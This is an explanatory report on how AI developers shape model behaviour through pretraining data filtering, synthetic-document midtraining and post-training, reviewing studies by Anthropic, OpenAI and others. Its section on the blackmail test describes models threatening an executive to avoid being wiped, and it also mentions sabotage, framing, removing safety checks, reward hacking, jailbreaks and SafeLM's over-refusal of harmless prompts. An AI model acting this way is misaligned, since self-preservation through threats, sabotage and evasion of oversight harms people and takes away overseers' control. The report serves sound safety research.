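# How AI labs shape model behaviour in pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and what they have said about it

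## The stages of training and what can be shaped in them

A large language model, the kind of program behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is trained in several rounds. In the first and largest, it learns to predict text. Later rounds turn it into an assistant and give it practice on tasks that a grader scores. Developers use the word alignment for making a model behave as they intend, and Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest, now say they do this in more than one round. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists model-written documents, example conversations and graded practice as means of alignment. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 *Safety Overview* of GPT-6 Astra that it had improved the model's alignment at points ranging from the mix of text in the first round to the way it grades the later practice.

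OpenAI divided the work differently in an October 2024 explainer. It said that pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model "intelligence", meaning the ability to predict, reason and solve problems. Post-training, the later work that turns the model into an assistant, aligns it to human values. OpenAI did filter its pretraining text at the time, but the filter it mentions in the explainer removes personal information to protect privacy and has little to do with how the model acts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) describes the assumption behind this division, which is that pretraining yields a "relatively neutral substrate", a capable text predictor with no particular values, and that everything that matters for conduct happens afterwards.

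### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) throughout an enormous body of text. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | all tokens before it). This formula does not distinguish good conduct from bad, so the model gets better at continuing both a villain's monologue and a safety manual.

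Developers choose the text used in pretraining. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company trained these downloadable models on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the company's 2026 flagship, a mixture of public data, data from partnerships, human-generated text and synthetic data (text written by a model). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a chat log but has no settled role of its own.

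Midtraining uses the same training objective as pretraining, but on a narrower set of text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes experiments in which a base model about the size of the company's o4-mini was trained further on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. Each document described an AI in a situation where it could misbehave, which action it chose, and why it rejected the alternative. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. This is a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining (340 million tokens is about 0.03% of one trillion), and the result is still a base model with somewhat different predictions, not a chat assistant.

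Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses the same formula, but the text consists of transcripts in which an assistant answers a user or works through a task with software tools. Usually only the assistant's part counts towards the score. The developer writes, commissions or generates the answers that the model should imitate, so the method needs someone or something that can already produce good ones. SFT can also change a model's character very little. In many of their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used a small, generic set of chats only to teach the model the conversation format, after the training whose effects they wanted to measure.

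In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers need a standard for recognising an ideal answer, but they don't have to write one. The grader may be a second model that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer (RL from human feedback, or RLHF), an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a language model with instructions on what to reward. The grader matters a great deal because training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that the developer never meant to reward.

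The term post-training covers both SFT and RL. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. His slides also show how quickly the methods have changed. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) in three steps: human demonstrations, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and RL against that reward model. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek made large-scale RL central to training its R1 model, alternating it with further rounds of SFT. By 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them back into one. A lab that says it shapes behaviour "in post-training" may therefore mean any of many different steps.

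### Knowledge, conduct and tendencies

A lab may be trying to change a model's knowledge, its conduct in particular situations, or its broader tendencies. Knowledge includes what the model has learned about itself. For example, a model may or may not be able to report the contents of Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Conduct includes whether the model declines when a user asks for malware. Broader tendencies, such as honesty or acceptance of human oversight, should show up even in situations that no training example resembles.

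Different kinds of training data suit different goals. To teach models the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues took sets of documents about Claude and converted each into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the reply gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer than models trained on the chats, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suspect that pretraining has accustomed models to learning facts from running prose, while chats mostly teach them how to use those facts. If so, a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself could teach the model that the assistant invents things. They say they don't fully understand the effect.

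The gap between conduct and tendencies causes more trouble, because conduct is much easier to measure. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like their test, its test scores improved, but its scores on a wider automated audit, which they had kept out of training, did not. Anthropic has described the underlying problem as examples that underspecify the rule. A model that sees an assistant decline fifty bad requests could be learning to avoid harm or to avoid a certain vocabulary. Anthropic's answer is model spec midtraining, which trains the model on synthetic documents that explain a specification and the reasons for it before the model sees any demonstrations. OpenAI has tried to shape tendencies through RL by mixing a small fraction of data that rewards beneficial traits into an otherwise standard run, then looking for improvement outside that data. Its *GPT-6 Astra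 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Alignment Values Training" alongside others on narrower topics such as obeying restrictions.

### The blackmail test

Much of the evidence on tendencies comes from honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The best known is the blackmail scenario in the 2025 case study on agentic misalignment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. "Agentic" means that the model acts through tools, such as an email account, rather than only answering as a chatbot would.

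In the version that Kutasov and colleagues excerpt, the model's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests and the task of reading a company's email and replying where appropriate. The model learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it and replace its mission. The chief executive has approved the plan, and a man named Kyle has full authority to carry it out. A colleague has objected without success. The model also learns that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him unless he calls off the wipe, raise legitimate concerns, or comply.

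Models from across the industry sometimes chose to make the threat. In one excerpt, a model wrote in its reasoning that the plan "could be considered blackmail" but put its assigned goal first. After training on conversations about ethical dilemmas, a model given the same emails considered five options and chose to comply, reasoning that the company had reached its decision through a legitimate process.

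Anthropic's set includes two companion scenarios, in which the model can sabotage research (a cancer project in one variant) or frame someone for a crime. OpenAI ran a lightly adapted blackmail scenario in its March 2026 experiments and added an oversight test, in which the model can make its own computing setup more efficient by removing safety checks.

The score is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, and scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable. Kutasov and colleagues report a starting score of 22% in one experiment, averaged over three scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4, and 65% in another, which was on synthetic documents and counted only blackmail. OpenAI deliberately used a model with no safety training so that the effect of midtraining would stand out. A fall within one experiment is therefore informative, but a comparison between Anthropic's scores and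 OpenAI's means very little.

The scenario's fame is also a problem for the test, because any model whose pretraining text postdates the 2025 publication may have been trained on descriptions of the scenario and could recognise it. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had pretrained before the case study came out. They also warn that a score of 0% on the current set of scenarios, which the later Claude Opus 4.5 got, does not guarantee the same result on others.

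### What a model falls back on

Claude 4 was Anthropic's newest model family when the case study appeared, and the company had to work out where the blackmail came from. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their behavioural training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether it had carried over from capabilities training. They came to favour a third explanation, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without agentic tool use, which had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models. Part of their case is that misbehaviour fell when they gave models more RL, even a model without any special preparation. This counts against the first explanation more than the second, because the RL in that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness. The result can't show what a long run of coding and mathematics tasks would do.

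If there was such a gap, the researchers suggest it was filled by the pretraining prior, the expectations about how an AI behaves that a model absorbs from its pretraining text. On this hypothesis, the model continues the blackmail prompt as it would the opening of a drama, and in the dramas it has read, especially science fiction, an AI facing shutdown tends to fight. (The worry that writing about dangerous AI could help produce it is called self-fulfilling misalignment.) As a check, the team changed the AI's name in variants of the cancer research scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though its rate as Claude was still quite high. So the safety training was partly tied to a character called Claude. But the experiment doesn't show that the fallback behaviour came from fiction, or from pretraining at all.

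Tice and colleagues offer a stronger version of the idea. They cite a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025), called alignment elasticity, that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. The difference matters in practice because more varied post-training could fill a gap, but elasticity would work against post-training even in the areas it had covered.

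Tice and colleagues add that pretraining accounts for most of the computing power and data used to make a modern model, so early tendencies may be hard to overwrite. The claim about computing power now looks outdated for the largest labs. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. Those shares cover everything the companies run, not the making of one model, and the later quarters are estimates. Still, if post-training and RL take more than half of a lab's computing, it is hard to treat their effect on a model as superficial.

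Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most developed account of how the stages fit together. To predict novels, interviews and forum arguments, a model has to learn to simulate the people in them. On this view, post-training elicits one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it, so a user who talks to Claude is talking to something roughly like a character in a story the model is generating. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, concludes that human-like behaviour is the default, so developers don't have to instil it, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

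If this is right, the objection that the model in the blackmail test was only continuing a melodrama loses much of its force, because an ordinary working session is also a text with a character in it. The question is then which character the model plays. The account also gives a reason to put admirable fictional AIs into training data, as Marks and colleagues recommend, because post-training can elicit only what the model has already learned.

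It is unsettled how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant character, and whether the account will hold for future models. There are already signs that it fits current models imperfectly. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, and found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The team took this to mean that the models had not fully attached to the Claude persona, and found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

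### One procedure under several names

This makes the stage between pretraining and post-training important, but developers have not agreed on what to call it. Kutasov and colleagues train a base model on synthetic articles and stories and call this synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Tice and colleagues train a model on similar text both during pretraining and shortly afterwards, and call this "alignment pretraining". OpenAI, using Tice and colleagues' documents, calls its training "alignment midtraining" but says in the same post that it "finetuned" the model on them. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a post about training Google's Gemini 3 Flash, uses the term "midtraining" in its text. Lambert labels a step in DeepSeek's recipe "reasoning SFT/mid-training", although that step teaches the model to reason and does not involve stories about AI.

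The boundaries between pretraining, midtraining and SFT are unclear because all three minimise the same loss, so no change of method marks where one ends. Some people separate midtraining from fine-tuning by dataset size and learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. They count training on a large corpus at a low rate as midtraining and on a small corpus at a higher rate as fine-tuning, so the boundary is a matter of degree. Others call any text that resembles web documents pretraining-style.

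The most reliable way to classify a training step is by its place in the sequence. By that test, Anthropic's SDF is midtraining, because it acts on a finished base model and comes before SFT and RL. It is not evidence that Anthropic changed the pretraining corpus, though the phrase "pretraining prior" can suggest otherwise. OpenAI's September sentence about GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, does refer to pretraining data. OpenAI's researchers chose midtraining for their experiments because a lab can test it at lower risk than a change to pretraining, but they acknowledged that an earlier intervention might have had a more lasting effect.

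## Pretraining: removing text and adding text

A developer can change what a model learns in pretraining by removing text from the corpus or adding text to it, without altering the training formula. Labs have mostly removed text, to stop a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more infectious. More recently, researchers have added text to change how the model expects an AI to behave. So far, removing text has worked well for limiting knowledge and rather poorly for improving conduct, while adding text has shown roughly the opposite pattern.

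### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Most frontier labs do basic filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford (2026) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which cites documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic also mentioned filtering in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These statements give few details. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) complain that none of the statements they found specifies what the company removed, how, how much, or how it checked that the filter worked. OpenAI did name a target for its gpt-oss models, hazardous knowledge about biology. Its September 2026 claim about the text used to train GPT-6 Astra concerns alignment instead. The detailed evidence on whether filtering works comes from research models.

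The case for filtering is that post-training mostly hides dangerous knowledge rather than removing it from the model's parameters. An attacker can recover it with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the safeguards. If the model is free to download, the attacker can also fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to produce models that never learn the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms from a keyword list and let the rest, over 90% of the corpus, through without further checks. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) could then decide which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than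 1% of the computing power that training did. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning scores did not fall.

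Filtering also withstood the team's attempt to undo it with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. That is more than ten times what the best post-training defences could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, and it failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they think an attacker would find it harder to get good data than to pay for more steps. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

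Filtered models can still use information given to them in a prompt. They answered well when given a paper's abstract and asked about its contents, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering, though an attacker with a search tool could also read the papers directly. This ability may be useful to a lab that keeps its models on its own servers, because it could connect only trusted users to a database of the missing material.

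The same team also tried adding text. They had a model rewrite the biothreat papers with false information and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining, hoping to make relearning harder. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

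### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

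The researchers first had to identify which tokens were medical, because nobody had labelled billions of words one at a time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked out about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that in "insert the catheter", for example, "insert the" could be labelled as well as "catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

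They tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking keeps the token in the model's input but leaves its −log p term out of the sum that training minimises, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also leaves out that term, and replaces the token with a blank placeholder so the model never sees it.

The slowdown from filtering is C/C′, where C is the computing used to train a filtered model and C′ is the computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was around 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size from 61 million parameters upwards, which is encouraging for anyone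 who wants to filter a frontier model, although frontier models are far larger than any tested.

A model that knows no medicine can still learn to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This fits their finding that filtered models struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease. A lab could probably teach such a model to refuse everything in the missing field, but would find it hard to make the model answer questions about one part of the field and refuse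 those about another.

### Why removal works less well on conduct

Filtering out rude or generally harmful text has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues guess that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies. A precise fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw them cannot easily reconstruct it, but a model needs no precise knowledge to be willing to help a criminal. A model may also need some idea of what bad behaviour looks like before it can learn to avoid it.

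An older proposal keeps the bad text and labels it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the pretraining corpus for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from all the text, and the developer later prompts it with the "good" marker. In models of 124 million parameters, very small even for 2023, the average toxicity score of the output (a probability between 0 and 1) fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Dropping the bad documents also reduced toxicity, but harmed general ability more. Labelling from the start worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels, so the researchers, who included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, argued that human preferences belong in pretraining.

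*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Carnegie Mellon University and partners, whose training combined labelling, filtering and a good deal of new text. The researchers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a model rewrite harmful pages in safer forms, such as lectures and podcasts, producing more than 100 billion tokens. One page, for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral essays. They also tagged harmful passages, and when generating text the model could avoid words likely to lead to the tag.

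With all of this in place, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Some of that drop seems to come from a general reluctance to answer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts in their tests. When they repeated its post-training with their own conversations, that rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

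### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Toxicity filters ignore a kind of text that may matter more for an AI's conduct, namely writing about AI. Besides science fiction, a pretraining corpus contains technical papers on deceptive models and forum posts that expect the worst. Models can take in statements of this kind and apply them in quite different situations, and the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment relies on this. (The name comes from a March 2025 essay by Alex Turner.)

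*Alignment Pretraining* tested this directly. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, plus 50 billion in midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced with other text. Two other versions kept all the original text and received about 1% of extra synthetic documents, in which an AI facing a high-stakes choice always behaves well in one set and badly in the other. OpenAI later drew on the same collection for its midtraining tests. Six language models wrote nearly 15 million documents for the project.

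The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The 2,671 "article" questions each had thousands of synthetic documents about similar scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the training text.

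The percentages below are the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The last two columns show results for the same models after identical post-training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "At the end" means a short extra round of training on one billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

| Change to the training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbook |
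|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned examples at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
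| Aligned examples at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Filtered, aligned examples throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Filtered, aligned examples in midtraining | 2.3 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Filtered, aligned examples at the end | 2.8 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Adding aligned examples throughout training cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, with an equally steep drop on the textbook questions. Filtering cut the rate only to 31%. Adding misaligned examples throughout training barely raised it above 45%, but adding the same kind of examples at the end of training raised it to 74%.

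Choosing at random between two options gives 50%, and so does always choosing the first, because the team showed each question in both orders. The unmodified model was the most prone to favouring an option by its position. Its 45% may therefore reflect confusion about the format as much as negative associations with AI, and some of the gap between it and the filtered model may have the same cause. This confusion can't explain the extreme results, 1% and 74%, which are strong evidence that text about AI can push a small base model's choices in either direction. The evidence that ordinary internet text does so is weaker.

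Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations, then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers where one is better. It closed some of the gaps but left large ones, such as 9% against 34% on the article questions. Oddly, the model with misaligned examples throughout ended up less misaligned than the unmodified one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though they say they don't understand the dynamics well.

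It is hard to say whether this would hold at a frontier lab. The post-training used no RL, and its safety examples were mainly about users asking for harmful things, which the test does not measure. Good post-training may also work as well without special documents. OLMo 2, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 7.7% on the article questions under the same instruction. This is not a controlled comparison because its pretraining data differs, but it makes 9% look less remarkable.

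### Why adding examples beat filtering

Tice and colleagues suggest that a filtered model has seen hardly any text about the dilemmas in the test, such as whether an AI should deceive its overseers, so it has not learned to prefer the honest option. In their account, the aligned documents teach that preference, since the AI in them often considers the bad option and rejects it. The base model trained with both filtering and aligned documents chose the misaligned action 4% of the time, against 9% with aligned documents alone, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training.

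Another part of the explanation is probably that the documents resemble the test. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format as the questions that did, and about similar concerns. Tice and colleagues also tried more distant material in midtraining, including old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to contain a kind and reliable AI companion. These stories did much worse than the targeted documents, which suggests that pleasant stories about robots may not be enough by themselves. The team's explanation is that either most of a novel is plot and scenery, or a model this small cannot apply a lesson from a friendly story to a high-stakes dilemma.

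The effects were also fairly narrow. Scores on standard personality traits hardly changed, and post-training removed most of the differences on darker traits such as psychopathy. The documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more broadly.

### Starting from the first token

Tice and colleagues used documents that describe an AI, whereas Minder and colleagues wanted the model to practise being the assistant from the beginning of pretraining. They had a language model read part of a web document and write a short first-person comment on it, as an assistant who holds the values in their own constitution. They then inserted the comment at a random point in the document, after a marker that signals a change of speaker. They did this for 51 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus, covering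 all the harmful documents and a matching amount of harmless text. The comments average 53 tokens and add about 0.55% to the training text.

They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the comments throughout and another only in midtraining, with the same quantity of comments in each. They also trained one model on unmodified data and one on data without the harmful documents. They then trained every version on the same 300,000 example conversations, in which the assistant answers in the style and with the values of the comments.

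The effect of timing differed across three tests. For resistance to jailbreaks, midtraining alone was enough, and slightly better than having the comments throughout. On questions about the constitution, early comments did better, by 14 percentage points on the harder ones. The gap was widest on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in a drug trial when the drug is saving lives. There, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 points less often than the midtraining version, which did no better than an unmodified model. The model with comments throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

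This result differs from the table above, in which documents added at the very end did nearly as well as documents added throughout, but the tests were also different. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents described choices much like those in their questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were further from anything in training. Perhaps late training is enough to teach a model the right answer to a familiar kind of question, but applying a value to an unfamiliar kind takes longer to learn. The evidence for this is thin. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, starting early added only 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take the growth from 4 to 19 points as a sign that the benefit increases with scale, but these are only two data points, and model size and training text changed together.

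The gain on the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training conversations expressed the same persona as the comments, a link that the researchers call persona binding. When the conversations used the original answers from the source datasets instead, most of the gain disappeared. A model post-trained on conversations that never mentioned a given article of the constitution still cited that article about a fifth as often as usual, while the unmodified model never cited it, so something did carry over from pretraining. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of every version, but the versions with early comments kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in all of them and recovered when the team mixed in 5% of the old safety examples. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the values would survive a long run of RL.

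### What pretraining can shape, and what it costs to try

Changes to pretraining text have altered how toxic a model's writing is, how often it gives in to jailbreaks, and which action it picks in a written dilemma. These results all come from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. None of the researchers ran the blackmail test or anything like it, because models this small can't work as agents. For the dilemmas, Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, because it often hedged or refused when writing freely. Choosing between two written options is quite different from acting over a long task with real tools.

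Even at this scale, each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They could not afford to repeat any with a different random starting point, so it is hard to tell a small real effect from noise. Their models trained with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower than the unmodified model on average over seven tests of general ability. The model that had the documents throughout training dropped most, falling 11 points behind the unmodified one on two of the reasoning tests. The drop may have come from the documents, from reshuffling the order of the data, or from chance.

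Training costs far more for a frontier lab. GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least eighteen times what these models read, and each token costs more to train on as models get larger. The filter itself costs little by comparison. If a new data mix does harm, the lab may find out only when the run is over, and the surest remedy is another run. If the lab adds a constitution to the corpus and later revises it, the old version would also remain in the model's earliest training.

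This makes the late variants attractive, despite doubts about how deeply they change the model. The extra training round at the end of the experiment by Tice and colleagues used one billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what the model had already trained on, and needed only a finished base model. After post-training, the model given this extra round chose the misaligned action on the article questions as rarely as the one trained on aligned documents from the start.

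## Midtraining on synthetic documents: Anthropic's account

Anthropic also shapes behaviour after pretraining. In the recipe that Kutasov and colleagues describe in *Teaching Claude Why*, the base model trains first on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then on a small set of generic chats, and then on RL tasks. This order lets the documents change what the model expects an AI to be like before it has to act as one.

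Anthropic already had some reason to think that documents could do this. In an earlier experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted, it generated one set of documents saying that Claude never reward hacks and another saying that it often does. The documents discuss reward hacking in general terms and contain no examples of a model doing it, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour. Training on them still changed how models behaved, and some of the change lasted through further post-training.

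### Blaming the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail mainly on the pretraining prior. They tested part of this explanation by running a scaled-down version of their post-training, focused on the alignment data, on a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early. So the alignment data probably wasn't causing the blackmail, but more of the same data wouldn't have fixed it either.

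Sonnet 4's worse behaviour under names other than Claude supports the same conclusion. If safety training improved one character but left the model's expectations about AIs in general mostly unchanged, then improving those expectations should help even if post-training stays the same. The researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts in accordance with the constitution. They trained a base model on the stories and then on the generic chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories significantly reduced misalignment on the honeypots, although they weren't specifically about blackmail or aimed at the kind of temptation in the tests.

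This is good evidence that the prior matters. It is weaker evidence that the prior caused the blackmail, since the stories might have supplied a new tendency strong enough to outweigh one that came from somewhere else. In an outside experiment, *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter open base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution. Every version of their model blackmailed more after SFT than before, including a control trained without the constitution documents. They conclude that SFT instilled the tendency. But the tendency may instead come from pretraining and show up only once the model can follow the format, because a base model is not capable enough as an agent to carry out a threat. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

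### How Claude writes the documents

A base model wrote the 14 million tokens of stories. Because a base model can only continue a text, the researchers wrote a prompt that would lead naturally into a story of the kind an author who had absorbed the constitution might write. They opened the prompt with the constitution, introduced as Anthropic's specification for Claude. They then wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude to understand this specification deeply and had asked it to write stories about superintelligent AI. The prompt ended with the title of one such story.

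For the larger corpus they used Claude, and the main difficulty was variety. Their solution is a fan-out, in which Claude generates categories, then subcategories, then several documents in each. The appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* goes through the process for a dataset that imitates internet text:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It splits each type into subtypes. One example is a French podcast with a reputation for scepticism about AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes.
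3. With the whole constitution in front of it, Claude drafts documents for each subtype. It can write several in one session, which makes it easier to keep them different from each other.
4. A new instance of Claude looks for places where the draft departs from the constitution and writes an improved version.
5. The team scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and keeps only the good ones.

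At every step, Claude also gets a preamble explaining that the documents should be ones that could plausibly have been in the pretraining corpus of a model well aligned with the constitution. This allows much material that never mentions the constitution, including fiction.

Most of the other rules limit the damage invented text could do. Claude may not include facts about the world beyond what the constitution contains, and it should avoid dates, links and experts with credentials, because a model trained on false details may later repeat them. It must also avoid a list of names that includes Chen, Sarah and Emily, evidently because Claude uses them too often. Documents may criticise the constitution, but they may not quote Claude violating it, since the model might conclude that this is how it behaves.

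The documents therefore describe conduct that the model doesn't reliably show yet. Anthropic is relying on the later stages of training to make a statement such as "Claude admits its mistakes" true.

Having Claude check its own work one document at a time misses faults that are only visible across a whole corpus. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the Google DeepMind post about Gemini 3 Flash, describes one that the researchers found in their own midtraining data. In many of the documents, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right. Any one of these would pass a review, but the researchers suspect that thousands of them gave the model a confused signal. They began using a language model to scan batches of documents for recurring patterns, and added the ones they found to a list of things to avoid. Anthropic's fan-out and its list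 of forbidden names address the same problem less directly.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of document. Some described Claude following the constitution, and some described AIs in general doing so. Others claimed that an AI which follows one part of the constitution also follows the rest, and the team hoped these would lead the model to treat the constitution's principles as a package. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as academic papers and podcasts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The team thinks that free discussion lets the model explore the constitution's details instead of treating it as a list of orders, and that a variety of formats also helps.

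### Documents against chats

Models learned the facts in Anthropic's constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chats. This held for every framing the team tried, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, how Claude tends to behave, and what Claude prefers. The gap was narrower on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues say this is because these questions test behaviour as much as knowledge, and chat data is good at changing behaviour.

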